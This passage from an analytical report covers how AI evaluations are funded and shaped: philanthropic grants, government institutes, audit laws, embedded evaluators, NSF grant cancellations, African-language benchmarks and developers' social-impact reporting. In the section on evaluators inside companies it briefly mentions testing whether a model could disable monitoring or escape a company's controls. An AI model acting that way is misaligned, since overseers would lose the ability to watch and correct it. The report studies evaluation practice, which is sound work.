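The public institutes also use tests that the philanthropy helped pay for. Coefficient Giving reports that the British institute and its American counterpart, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), used LAB-Bench and Cybench, a hacking benchmark, when they tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Cybench came from Stanford. Good Ventures' *Stanford University — LLM Cybersecurity Benchmark* (2024) records a grant of $2,937,000 to the university in July 2024. The Stanford team published the benchmark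 that August, so it had probably done much of the work before the award, and the grant may have paid mostly for later work.

Tools and ideas moved in both directions between safety philanthropy and government institutes. Open Philanthropy told applicants in 2023 that the British institute was using METR's standard format for tasks. In 2025 Coefficient Giving encouraged applicants to use Inspect, the institute's free testing software, and took several of its research questions from the institute's own list. It also pointed to the institute's earlier request for evaluations of "extreme risks". Developers contributed ideas too. In its 2023 call, Open Philanthropy cited the tests in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as examples of what it would fund.

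This sharing saves money and makes results easier to compare. But when a developer, a charity and a government all test models' hacking ability, their choices shouldn't count as three independent judgments that hacking deserves the most attention, because they read the same papers, ask many of the same people for advice and sometimes run the same benchmark.

### Laws, codes and promises

Regulators can affect testing without paying for it. According to Dave and colleagues, a government can require tests, force developers to disclose results, or publish voluntary guidance. Until 2025, the United States required some developers to report on their models. When a law names a risk, a developer has to find staff or contractors to deal with it and budget for that work, which it might not do if the work were voluntary.

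Companies can choose whether to sign the European Union's code of practice, but signing gives them a recognised way to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for the most powerful general-purpose models. The code's four main risks, which range from CBRN weapons to loss of control, overlap heavily with those in the philanthropic calls. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the code also includes third-party evaluations.

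The US state of Illinois has gone further with its law SB 315. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, the law requires large developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. Developers must also hire a third party every year to audit whether they comply with the law's requirements for the framework.

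An audit of this kind can be done without testing the model. If a developer's framework promises to test every new model for hacking before release, an auditor can check records and interview staff to confirm that the company ran the tests. The law therefore creates steady work for auditors, but how much new testing it produces depends on what developers promise. A company could respond by writing a vaguer framework that is easier to satisfy.

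Besides addressing severe risks, the AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as those that courts use, to be accurate, but Finck points out that this requirement has produced no benchmark for legal reasoning. Rules about severe risks had an advantage because developers, charities and public institutes had already built tests for those risks. A regulator can write "assess the risk of cyberattack" and expect companies to know roughly what to do.

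Outside auditing could cover a wider range of problems. *Frontier AI Auditing*, whose many co-authors include staff at METR and Apollo Research, proposes that auditors examine misuse, unintended behaviour, information security and harms that emerge from social use. Its examples include unreliable performance and addiction to AI, which are rarely tested now. It also recommends that companies, charities and governments invest in better auditing methods, and calls for research into ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they inspect.

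### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. This addresses a weakness in earlier testing, because most outsiders have seen only the model and not the systems around it. An evaluator can question a model to find out whether it can describe how to disable a monitoring program, but needs to see the developer's own monitoring at work to learn whether it would catch the model doing so. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* compares this approach with on-site inspection, which is common in nuclear power.

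Embedded work draws effort towards the same severe risks, even without new grants. Few people can judge whether an AI agent might escape a company's controls, and one who spends six months embedded at Anthropic can't build a public benchmark during that time. The subjects that most need inside access, such as loss of control and model theft, are already priorities for safety funders. Testing how well a chatbot answers questions in Yoruba doesn't require inside access, so the pledges don't help with it.

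Kalkar and colleagues warn against making such arrangements normal. They argue that evaluation on the companies' terms encourages a narrow idea of independent testing, focused on what developers need to know rather than what hospitals, schools or the public need. They also warn of capture by industry and of "ideological capture", in which evaluators come to share one view of AI and its risks. The close ties among the funders and evaluators of severe-risk tests make the warning about ideological capture credible, although people can share a view because the evidence supports it.

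Commercial firms are also entering the field. Kalkar and colleagues report that Anthropic has partnered with the consulting company Accenture to create a full-service evaluation business. They also say that disputes over what evaluators may publish already threaten evaluators' independence. A consulting firm could sell tests of ordinary work, as well as of severe risks, to its clients in banking, retail and health care. The contracts would determine whether anyone outside those companies learned the results.

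## Academic grants and the rewards of academic publishing

University researchers have no model to sell, so they could test whatever companies and safety funders neglect, but they need grants to do the work and publications to keep their jobs. Although grants and careers reward different things, both make it easier to build a new benchmark than to maintain an old one.

### What a grant pays for and what a career rewards

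A research grant usually pays for one project over a few years, including students' wages and some compute. For example, the National Science Foundation (NSF), a US federal agency, committed $881,188 to a four-year MIT-affiliated project on why people believe misinformation on social media, The Tech (2025) reported.

NSF usually takes six months for technical review and another month for administration before it makes an award, according to Judge Cronan's 2025 opinion in *New York v. National Science Foundation*. A team that proposes in January to study a particular chatbot may get its money in August, after a newer version has come out. The delay is less of a problem for a benchmark, because the team can run it on whichever models are newest.

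NSF judges proposals partly on their potential to advance knowledge. A first benchmark of legal reasoning in Portuguese would clearly meet that criterion. A plan to correct 40 wrong answers in an existing benchmark and rerun it every spring would be harder to present as an advance in knowledge, even if more people would use the result.

An academic career depends on publishing papers and on how often other researchers cite them. A new benchmark can produce a paper within a year, and many of the later papers that use the benchmark will cite it. Someone who repairs the benchmark gets much less credit, because users mostly keep citing the original. Field studies are riskier. A doctoral student who wants to study a tutoring chatbot in 20 schools needs the schools' permission and several years, and may find no effect.

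Adoption by an AI developer is an especially valuable reward. Open Philanthropy gave a Princeton team more than $1 million seven months after the team released SWE-bench, a benchmark that developers were keen to use. The prospect of such rewards can draw academics towards the subjects companies care about, even when a public agency pays their salaries.

### The review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review led from the University of Oxford, examined benchmarks published at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. Of 46,114 papers from 2018 to 2024, 2,189 mentioned both benchmarks and language models in their titles or abstracts. An OpenAI model narrowed these to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept 445. The review included only papers that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, so it can't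 show how much work researchers do to maintain existing benchmarks.

One expert answered a list of questions about each paper's definitions, tasks, scoring and claims. A second expert sorted the answers into standard categories, which the first then checked. The team repeated the review for 46 of the papers, and agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This agreement is only moderate, so the percentages are approximate, especially where they depend on judgment.

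Only 16.0% of the benchmarks came with uncertainty estimates or statistical tests for comparing models. Suppose one model gets 80% of 500 questions right and another gets 82%. Each score has a margin of error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the difference could easily be luck. A reader who sees only the scores may think the second model is better.

Most papers (78.2%) defined what they set out to measure, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. "Harmlessness", for example, means different things to different researchers. By these figures, only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition.

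The review also states that 38.2% of benchmarks reuse data from earlier benchmarks or human exams, which is probably too low. Elsewhere, it gives 38.2% as the share that reuse exams and other existing sources, and 42.6% as the share that reuse earlier benchmarks. The share that reuse either must therefore be at least 42.6%.

Reusing old questions can weaken a test. Bean and colleagues give the example of the AIME, a school mathematics competition that developers often cite. Contestants can't use calculators, so the problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's AIME score is therefore weak evidence of how well it handles large numbers, which are difficult for language models. Old questions are also more likely to have appeared in a model's training data, so the model may be reproducing answers it was trained on.

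### How much small budgets explain

Cost probably explains some of the benchmark design choices that Bean and colleagues found, particularly how answers are marked. In their review, 81.3% of benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, where a program checks whether an answer is identical to the correct one. Only 13.0% used human ratings. The reviewers note that free-text answers are more realistic but cost more to evaluate. Fewer than 10% of benchmarks used complete real-world tasks.

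The evidence that small budgets cause reuse is weaker. Bean and colleagues didn't compare the budgets of teams that reused questions with those of teams that wrote their own. Researchers may also reuse an exam because experts have already checked it, or an old benchmark to compare their results with earlier ones. AI developers have far more money than universities and still announce scores on school competitions. And 43.3% of the benchmarks contained new handwritten questions, which suggests that many teams had enough labour to write them.

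Lack of money is an even weaker explanation for the missing statistics. Repeating a test several times is expensive, but a researcher who has already recorded each model's answers can calculate a basic margin of error in minutes. Researchers more likely leave it out because conferences accept papers without it. If so, larger grants would change little unless reviewers also began to ask for statistics.

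These weaknesses may not be specific to universities. Companies publish at the same conferences, and the review doesn't report separate results for them. It also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review. The review is good evidence about what leading conferences accept, but it can't show whether academic funding produces worse benchmarks than commercial funding.

### The NSF terminations of 2025

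In April 2025 NSF began cancelling existing grants, including many on misinformation and on diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). Because the reason was political and unrelated to how easy the subjects were to study, the episode is a useful test of how a change in a funder's priorities affects measurement.

The April 18 statement in NSF's *Updates on Priorities* (2025) requires efforts to widen participation in science not to favour some groups over others. An accompanying FAQ adds that NSF will not support research aimed at combating misinformation if it could be used to infringe Americans' free speech. Officials contended that such research had led to the censorship of conservatives, but Myers (2025), in *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants to Study Online Misinformation*, found no evidence that any of the studies had this effect. AI remained one of the administration's stated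 priorities, so NSF was withdrawing from certain questions about society rather than from AI research as a whole.

As of May 21, 2025, NSF's public list contained 1,752 terminated grants worth $1.4 billion, according to COSSA's *NSF Releases List of Terminated Grants*. In a court declaration, NSF's acting director put the number of terminations at 1,665 by May 28. Almost half of the listed grants, 839, were for science and mathematics education.

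The $1.4 billion overstates the loss because researchers had already spent some of it. NSF had paid out $513,101 of the MIT-affiliated grant when it ended the project about ten weeks early. Scott (2026), in *NSF grant data update*, puts the unspent value of grants still terminated in June 2026 at $762 million, using figures from Grant Witness, a project that tracks the cancellations.

Journalists and researchers have described several cancelled AI-related projects, but few involved measuring AI. Myers reported on one at the Rochester Institute of Technology to design a tool for detecting AI-generated videos and photos. IBJ's *Federal science cuts roil university labs* mentions two others, one on using AI to reduce bias in medical information and one that taught people about AI and corrected misconceptions. A University of Maryland team was building software to help online forums flag posts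 that broke their rules, including misinformation, according to The Diamondback (2025).

GenderMag, a method for finding software features that work less well for some users because of their gender, was the closest to a test of bias. NSF rescinded two GenderMag grants a few weeks after approving the project's latest annual report, according to *Political and Ideological Pressure in Software Engineering Research* (2026). But GenderMag is used to examine software in general. None of these projects was clearly a benchmark of bias in AI systems, although the 1,752 grants on the list may include some.

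NSF told the court that it had found grants to cancel through keyword searches and other analysis. This method may have caught projects that had little to do with the stated policy. Eric Wustrow, a computer engineer in Colorado, lost a grant that funded his work on helping people get around internet censorship in countries such as China. He suspected that officials had searched for the word "censorship" and ignored its context.

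AI researchers frequently use the word "bias", often in a purely statistical sense, and might now avoid it in grant proposals or stop proposing work on the subject. NSF says it has no list of forbidden words, but it returns proposals that don't fit its priorities without completing their review, so researchers who expect that outcome have good reason to propose something else.

### What the courts restored

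On June 23, 2025, a federal court in California ordered NSF to reinstate grants to University of California researchers that it had cancelled by form letter. NSF restored 114 awards at 45 institutions by the end of the month. The Guardian (2025) reported that Grant Witness later counted 420 reinstatements among nearly 2,000 cancelled grants.

Other challenges failed, at least at first. In August, Judge Cronan refused to restore grants in 16 states because claims for money from the federal government probably belonged in a different court. The states dropped their case later that month, according to the Oregon Department of Justice's *NSF Funding* (2025). Doyle (2025) reported in *Trump's NSF wins early legal dispute over canceled grants* that another judge declined in September to pause the cancellations in a suit by physics teachers and others, though at least part of the suit could continue.

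The Ninth Circuit appeals court then narrowed the California order on May 26, 2026 (*Thakur v. Trump*, 2026). It kept the court order in force for researchers who had lost grants because of the president's orders against DEI, finding that the agencies had probably violated the First Amendment by trying to suppress views the government disliked. But it reversed the order for researchers whose only argument was that the form letters lacked an explanation. The surviving part concerns DEI, so a Californian project that NSF cancelled solely for studying misinformation has probably lost its protection.

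### What happened to measurement

The cancellations stopped some work before it could produce results. The Maryland forum project was due to finish that summer, and Katie Shilton, one of its researchers, said she had no idea how the team would complete it. Reinstating a grant doesn't always undo the damage, because staff may have left. NSF also reset restored grants to their original end dates, so teams that needed to make up lost time had to request an extension.

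A fall in new awards may matter more in the long run. The Association of American Universities (AAU) reports that NSF made about 8,650 awards in the 2025 fiscal year, down from an average of about 11,380 between 2021 and 2024. Partway through the 2026 fiscal year, it had made 2,179, compared with an average of 5,865 by the same point in those earlier years. Existing grants are also still being disrupted. *New Grant Disruptions at NSF* (Ross, 2026) reports the first outright termination since 2025 and the suspension of 18 grants at Berkeley over claims about undisclosed foreign funding.

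Nobody has shown how many tests of AI the cancellations prevented, or whether other funders supported the work instead. Researchers could investigate this by comparing later publications by people who lost grants with those by similar people who kept theirs. If tests of bias became rarer only among those who lost grants, that would be good evidence that the cancellations reduced such testing. It is still early for this comparison, since many papers published in 2025 and 2026 will have relied on work done before the cuts.

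Tracing papers to their funders is also difficult, because authors write funders' names in many ways. In *Linking Global Science Funding to Research Publications*, Dalsgaard, Silva and Ai (2026) collected 7.4 million versions of funders' names and matched 1.9 million to organisations. The matched names accounted for 72% of the mentions of funders in their database. Nearly all the unmatched names appear rarely, so a study of NSF should be feasible, but small foundations would be much easier to miss.

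### What academics measure that companies don't

Academic benchmarks appear to focus less on programming than commercial ones. In the Oxford-led review, 5.7% of benchmarks tested code generation, compared with about 11% of those in the developers' announcements that Baack and colleagues studied. The review's benchmarks more often covered reasoning (18.5%) and alignment (8.1%), which concerns whether models behave as people intend. The comparison between the two studies is rough because they cover different years and define their categories differently, but it suggests that testing could become narrower as the academic share of benchmark authors falls.

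Academics can also criticise the tests that everyone else relies on. An Oxford-led study used 29 experts to look for faults in 445 benchmarks, and no developer would gain much by paying for such work. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) lists the team's funding. Many members had scholarships or fellowships, which support a person and often leave the choice of subject to the student and supervisor. One also had a grant from Meta for research on evaluating language models.

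The same list includes public funders in Britain, Germany, Spain and Switzerland, as well as the European Commission. The American orders don't bind them, so a team in Madrid or Zurich could continue to study misinformation after NSF stopped paying for it. One member of the Oxford-led team had a systemic safety grant from Britain's AI Security Institute, so a government body known for testing severe risks can also support research on the quality of tests in general. But European money won't necessarily fill the gaps that NSF left. For example, a test of how well an American hospital's chatbot serves its Spanish-speaking patients needs access to that hospital, and a European research council has little reason to pay for it.

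## Low-resource languages

A hospital that wants to know how well a chatbot serves its Spanish-speaking patients can start from existing tests, because Spanish is one of the most heavily tested languages in AI. A clinic in Senegal whose patients speak Wolof has far fewer tests to start from. Wolof is a low-resource language, one with little digital text or labelled data.

A language is called low-resource when little data exists in it, regardless of how many people speak it. Icelandic has fewer than half a million speakers but far more text online than Hausa, which has tens of millions. The amount of text also varies greatly among African languages. *AfroBench* (Ojo, Ogundepo and colleagues, 2023) cites a collection of web text with about 2.4 gigabytes in Swahili but only 5 megabytes, roughly the length of the Bible, in Wolof.

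Test builders often advertise how many languages they cover, but a language can be counted on the basis of one easy task. *Where Are We?* (Adebara, Toyin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Sahara, a benchmark covering 517 African languages. For 472 of them, the only task is to identify which language a text is in. A model could identify the language of a vaccination leaflet without understanding what it says. Counting languages also gives Hausa the same weight as Tjwao, a Zimbabwean language with very few speakers left. A representation ratio based on speaker numbers would correct the weighting, but it would still count a trivial test as coverage.

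### What surveys of benchmarks found

In *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World*, Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) examined 51 multilingual benchmarks containing 242 datasets in 219 languages. They had an AI model extract the languages, tasks and methods from each benchmark's paper, then checked the results by hand. Many benchmarks reuse the same data, so they counted datasets rather than benchmarks.

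One study sorted languages into six classes by how much data exists for each. The ten languages in the top class have tests for a median of 14 out of 15 kinds of task, including mathematics, coding and safety. The 160 languages in the bottom three classes typically have tests for one to three. In one of the two lowest classes, translation makes up 29% of the tests, and classification, such as deciding whether a tweet is positive or negative, makes up 25%. Coding, safety and following instructions make up about 1% each.

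People, including Hausa speakers, probably want a chatbot mostly for tasks other than classifying tweets. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Bitter Lesson Learned from 2,000+ Multilingual Benchmarks*, sorted 10,000 user requests in each of six major languages and found that 30% to 45% asked for help with writing. The requests came from websites used largely for research, and none were in a low-resource language.

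Few safety tests cover these languages. Uppadhyay and colleagues found only about 25 safety tests in the whole collection, counting each language of a dataset separately, and nearly all were in better-resourced languages. A broader definition of safety would raise the count, because AfroBench, which is in their survey, includes a hate-speech dataset in 15 African languages. But it would add little evidence about how safely a model behaves, since recognising an abusive tweet is very different from refusing to help someone make a poison.

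The survey gives conflicting figures for languages with only one dataset, 36% (about 79 languages) and 48 languages (22%). Either way, dozens of languages each depend on a single dataset, where an error could go unnoticed.

Wu and colleagues studied a much larger sample of 2,024 papers from 2021 to 2024. A language model screened the abstracts, and the researchers reviewed the remaining papers by hand. They excluded English-only benchmarks and tests of translation and language identification. English still came first, with nearly 1,000 appearances, ahead of Chinese, Spanish, French and German. This is partly because researchers who test a model in a language like Hausa often test it in English too for comparison, so the lead of the other major languages is better evidence of skew.

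The two studies report different rates of translation, probably mostly because they count different units. Wu and colleagues report that 61.4% of benchmarks used no translation, 13.2% used human translators, and about 19% used a named machine-translation tool. Uppadhyay and colleagues report that 56% of their material is translated from English. If a team translates one English test into 50 languages, Wu and colleagues count one benchmark, while Uppadhyay and colleagues count 50 combinations of dataset and language. Most benchmarks can therefore be original even if most languages depend heavily on translations.

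Wu and colleagues attribute about 70% of the benchmarks to academic groups, and at least 40% to five countries: China, India, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. Language testing therefore depends heavily on academic funders, who have their own reasons to favour the languages spoken in their countries.

### Why a good test is expensive

Wu and colleagues estimate that the benchmarks in their sample cost more than $11 million, although their abstract says "tens of millions of dollars". They reached the lower figure by assuming each example cost 10 cents, which implies about 110 million examples. They recorded dataset sizes only in broad bands, such as 10,000 to 100,000 examples, so the number of examples is also approximate.

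Ten cents is probably too much for an automatically collected tweet and far too little for an expert-written question. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a test of Indian languages and culture with 2,278 questions, for which OpenAI and its partners recruited 261 experts. At 10 cents a question, the test would have cost about $228, or less than a dollar per expert.

To test whether a chatbot gives sound advice in Wolof about a baby with a fever, a charity needs people who know both Wolof and medicine to write the questions and say what a good answer contains. Such people are scarce and already have jobs. Their usual pay is hard to establish because only 17 of the 51 benchmarks in the survey by Uppadhyay and colleagues disclose what the people who prepared the data earned.

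A charity could save money by translating an English medical test, and could reuse the same questions in 50 other languages. But translated questions keep the assumptions of the original. A question about when to call an ambulance is of little use in a village without one. Adebara and colleagues found that translated tests in African languages contain many borrowed words and sometimes have the wrong labels. Yoruba, for example, has few adjectives, so a translator may have to turn an English adjective into a noun or verb. The label copied from English would then be wrong in a test that asks a model to identify adjectives.

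Wu and colleagues ranked 30 models by their benchmark scores and compared the rankings with users' votes on Chatbot Arena, now called Arena. For Chinese, a test built from real Chinese exams had a correlation of 0.68 with the votes, where 1 would mean identical rankings. MMLU, the American set of exam questions, reached 0.47 in a machine translation and 0.49 in a version that used human translators. Paying for better translation therefore helped very little compared with starting from local questions.

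This result comes from one local test in one of the world's best-resourced languages. Machine translation is much worse in Wolof than in Chinese, so human translators would probably improve a Wolof test more. The subject of the test matters too. Scores on a translated set of school mathematics problems correlated at 0.86 with Chinese users' votes, more strongly than scores on the local exams did. Translation can therefore save money for a funder who mainly wants to test arithmetic, but probably not for one interested in health advice.

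The charity also has to mark the answers. If a language has no standard spelling, a program that compares answers with an answer key will mark many correct ones wrong. The usual cheap alternative is to have a second AI model grade the answers, but a model that performs poorly in Wolof may mark a fluent answer correct even if it recommends a dangerous dose.

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reviews research on such judges. Of 650 papers that mentioned them, only 33 used them to evaluate text in multilingual or low-resource settings, though the search covered only titles and abstracts and may have missed some. In the papers it found, most researchers relied on one judge, and some trusted its verdicts without checking them in the languages concerned. The review also warns that judges often overrate answers in low-resource languages. The charity would therefore need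 human experts to check at least a sample of the judge's marks, which would reduce the saving.

Running a finished test is cheaper than building one but can still strain an academic budget. Ojo and colleagues paid about $2,500 to run AfroBench on each of two commercial models and another $1,200 for access to open models through a hosting service. They say cost limited how many models they could test. They also made a smaller version, with seven tasks in English and 14 African languages, to make adding new models cheaper.

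### What donors pay for in Africa

Masakhane, a pan-African research community founded in 2019, has helped build many of the datasets and tests for African languages. *The value of inclusion of African Languages in AI* (Chair, 2026) describes the work of the Masakhane African Languages Hub, which Chair directs. The hub's funders include the Gates Foundation, Google.org, Microsoft's AI for Good Lab, Canada's International Development Research Centre and the British foreign ministry.

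The Hub plans benchmarks in up to 100 African languages, so some of this money does pay for tests. Its plans for training data are more specific. It aims to collect 500 hours of speech in each of 50 languages. Chair says 500 hours is enough to adapt a speech-recognition model to make about one error per ten words.

LINGUA Africa, a programme the Hub runs with the Gates Foundation, Microsoft and Google.org, shows more clearly what donors want. Microsoft's *LINGUA Africa Open Call* suggests different limits for three kinds of project but allows exceptions.

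| Main purpose of the project | Cash, up to | Computing credits, up to |
|---|---|---|
| Creating datasets | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Building models, tools or benchmarks | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Using language technology in a real setting | $250,000 | $400,000 |

The best-known figure, $250,000, is the suggested limit for putting a product to use, not for building a benchmark. A team that wants to build a benchmark can expect at most $100,000 in cash and competes with teams that want to build models and tools.

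LINGUA Africa received more than 800 applications from 64 countries, 85% of them from Africa, and funded 26, or about 3%, according to Brittle Paper's *Masakhane Names 26 Grantees for LINGUA Africa* (2026). The Masakhane African Languages Hub says that some awards consist only of computing credits. Aimuengheuwa (2026), in *Microsoft, Partners Launch $1 Million+ ‘LINGUA Africa Open Call’ Initiative*, puts the programme's size at over $1 million. If it spends exactly $1 million, the average award will be about $38,000. By comparison, Open Philanthropy's 2023 call for agent benchmarks offered grants typically starting at $300,000.

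None of the 26 project titles in Microsoft's *Announcing LINGUA Africa Open Call Awardees* mentions a benchmark or evaluation. Half mention a corpus, dataset or similar resource. Ten mention health or clinical work, including a speech dataset on maternal and child health in five East African languages and a Kinyarwanda tutor for community health workers. Four are about farming and two are about law or justice.

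Titles are a rough guide to how much testing is funded, because a team that builds a speech recogniser will normally test it, and many datasets include a portion reserved for testing. Microsoft's list doesn't give the size of each award or how the teams will divide the money, so the share spent on tests is unknown, though it is probably small.

The chosen projects fit the donors' stated priorities, which were health, agriculture, education, financial inclusion and public services. The donors also asked applicants to explain who would benefit. An AI farming adviser in Chichewa can help farmers directly, while a Chichewa benchmark helps them only if a developer uses the results to improve a model the farmers later use. A donor who wants to show benefits within a few years therefore has good reason to choose the adviser.

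Spending on data first may also help speakers more. Ojo and colleagues compared large general-purpose models with older, smaller models trained for particular tasks in African languages. Where task-specific training data existed, the smaller models scored about 11.5 points higher on average than the best general-purpose model. Researchers would have needed training data to close this gap, although a new benchmark could have revealed it.

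Donors' priorities broaden the range of subjects that benchmarks cover. In the sample that Wu and colleagues collected, only 4.5% of benchmarks drew on health material and 3.8% on law, while news and social media together accounted for about 30%. Researchers can easily copy news articles and tweets from the web. A recording of a midwife talking to a patient in Acholi is much harder to obtain, and few funders other than a donor or a health ministry would have a reason to pay for it.

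### OpenAI's test for a large market

IndQA shows what a company may do when a language has many potential customers. Its questions are in 12 languages, including English and Hinglish (a mixture of Hindi and English), and cover ten subjects, such as food, history, religion and everyday life. Native-level speakers wrote the questions in each language, and other experts reviewed them. An AI model marks the answers using criteria written for each question.

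OpenAI paid for the expensive elements that translated tests lack. It said it began with India because about a billion people there don't use English as their main language and the country is ChatGPT's second-largest market. At least seven of India's official languages have more than 50 million speakers. OpenAI says it wants to create similar tests for other languages and regions, but a company that starts with its largest markets will get to languages like Wolof late, if at all.

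OpenAI's needs also affect how others can use IndQA. The company kept only questions that most of its own strongest models had failed to answer acceptably, so that scores would have room to rise. This may put its models at a disadvantage against competitors' models. Because the questions differ between languages, a higher score in Tamil than in Odia doesn't show that a model is better at Tamil. OpenAI plans to use the test mainly to track improvement over time within a family of models. That suits a developer, but an Indian state choosing a chatbot for its schools would want to compare products and languages.

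Commercial interest in languages extends beyond India. OpenAI had already published a human-translated version of MMLU, and Ojo and colleagues use its questions in three languages spoken in Africa. But OpenAI now considers that test saturated.

### What changed with other funders

AfroBench received support from Canadian research funders, a grant from Microsoft, and free computing credits from Google and OpenAI. The Canadian funders were not seeking customers in Africa. Several of the researchers belong to Masakhane, so they probably chose the subject themselves, and the funders mattered mainly because they left them free to do so.

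AfroBench covers 64 African languages and 15 kinds of task. Megaverse, an earlier multilingual evaluation, covered 16 African languages and concentrated on tasks such as labelling parts of speech. AfroBench's coverage is still uneven, since 60% of its languages appear in fewer than five of its datasets. Ojo and colleagues used a smaller version of the benchmark for a fairer comparison with English. The table shows average scores for four models from 2024.

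| Model | English | 14 African languages | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 85.1 | 66.0 | 19.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 82.6 | 62.8 | 19.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B (Google, open) | 80.6 | 43.5 | 37.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B (Meta, open) | 80.0 | 39.9 | 40.1 |

In English, the best and worst of these models score only about five points apart. A clinic that saw those scores might reasonably choose an open model, which it could run on its own computers without paying for each query. In the African languages the gap is 26 points, and the same choice would be a serious mistake. Newer models have probably narrowed some of these gaps, so the scores are better evidence of what English tests can miss than of how well AI handles African languages today.

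Sahara also relied mainly on Canadian research money. The best model it tested, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, averaged 38.9 across the tasks and translated from African languages into English much better than in the other direction. A health chatbot built on such a model might understand a question in an African language and still give a garbled answer.

AfroBench and Sahara both relied mostly on existing data, and only one of AfroBench's 22 datasets was new. Datasets that donors fund can therefore end up in benchmarks years later. LINGUA Africa expects its projects to release openly licensed resources, which would let other researchers turn them into benchmarks.

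Differences in testing between regions also suggest that organised support matters. The survey by Uppadhyay and colleagues found tests for 39 languages in the Atlantic-Congo family, which includes Swahili, Yoruba and Wolof. That is more than for any family except Indo-European, and the survey attributes nearly all of it to benchmarks that focus on Africa. Swahili appears in at least 19 datasets, alongside Hindi, Chinese, Spanish and Arabic. By contrast, the survey found tests for only two Quechuan languages, although millions of people in the Andes speak them, and for none of the Oceanic languages, such as Samoan and Fijian. Africa has far more people and languages than either region, so funding can't explain the whole difference.

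Adebara and colleagues offer another explanation, which has little to do with AI funders. Languages with official status or very many speakers tend to have more datasets. Amharic, long used by the Ethiopian state, has 11 in Sahara, whereas most languages have one. Governments that run schools, courts and newspapers in a language create the text from which researchers build tests. In Nigeria, English is the official language, and only three of 512 Indigenous languages have regional recognition. The argument is plausible, but the study doesn't separate the effect of official status from that of number of speakers. Yoruba has ten datasets and Hausa has nine, though neither has national official status in Nigeria.

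Better tests have so far had little effect on what developers report. Uppadhyay and colleagues examined 23 model releases from 2024 to 2026 and found that developers reported no multilingual tests for 35% of them and multilingual safety tests for only four. Almost none of the releases used AfroBench or similar benchmarks. Only one of the 15 most publicised benchmarks of 2025 was multilingual.

The cost of building tests can't explain this, because AfroBench already exists and is free to use. A full run cost outsiders about $2,500 per commercial model. Newer models may cost several times as much to test, but that would still be trivial for a company that trains them. Developers may run such tests privately, or may think few of their customers care about the results. The New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments, announced at the India AI Impact Summit, call for stronger evaluation across languages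 and cultures. Developers could begin to meet that commitment by publishing AfroBench scores with their next models.

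## Long-run effects on society

A developer can find out how its model handles Yoruba by running AfroBench this week. Some of AI's effects on society are just as quick to test, but others appear only after people have used AI for months or years. Before buying a tutoring chatbot, a school can check whether it marks the same essay lower when the pupil has a foreign name, and whether it reveals one pupil's private details to another. But the school can't test in advance whether its pupils will still be able to write an essay on their own after three years with the chatbot.

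Testers can measure bias, privacy leaks and energy use before the public uses a model. Lost skills, misplaced trust, job losses, emotional dependence and the concentration of power in a few companies are harder to measure at that stage, because they depend on how people and institutions respond to AI as well as on the model.

### What developers report at release

*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) examined effects of the first kind, using 186 reports that developers published when they released a model and 248 later sources, such as research papers and public rankings. Outsiders produced 211 of the later sources and developers produced 17. In the other 20, developers tested their own models alongside competitors' models.

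The researchers looked for seven subjects: bias and stereotypes, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. They scored each source from 0 to 3 on each subject. A 0 meant the source reported nothing, a 1 meant a vague statement such as "we check for bias", a 2 meant a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and a 3 meant enough detail to understand the result in context.

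Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. Part of this gap comes from how the researchers found their sources. A developer's report scored 0 on every subject it left out, whereas the researchers included outside papers because they evaluated at least one of the subjects. A paper about bias in language models will naturally describe its bias tests in detail. The averages are still good evidence that readers who want details have to look beyond the release documents.

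The 0.77 may be too high for those documents. Weighting the study's quarterly averages by the number of models gives only 0.56 for the 186 release reports, so the higher figure probably includes reports that developers published later. All of these scores measure how much a source discloses, and Reuel and colleagues didn't judge whether the tests were sound.

Outsiders can't supply all the information that developers omit. Anyone with access to a model can test it for stereotypes, but only the developer knows how much electricity the training used or what it paid the people who labelled the data. About 8% of the release reports covered data and moderation labour at all, and outsiders published almost nothing on it.

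### Why reports on energy and bias got thinner

The table combines the quarterly scores for release reports into yearly averages, again weighted by the number of models.

| Year of release | Models | Environmental costs | Bias | Sensitive content | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.2 |

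Some of the fall could come from changes in which developers released models, especially since 2022 had only 17 models. But Reuel and colleagues also found declines within single companies. Meta reported bias tests in detail for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but mentioned them only vaguely for its latest release. Google and Anthropic showed similar trends. The bias score recovered to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, although that quarter had only 11 models.

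The researchers interviewed ten people at for-profit and non-profit developers in September 2025 to find out why developers report what they do. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". This person also said that bias wasn't a priority and that the company played it down in the current political climate. The interviews took place a few months after NSF began cancelling grants on misinformation and diversity. Another interviewee called the environment "a touchy subject" and said that companies leave the figures out to avoid looking bad.

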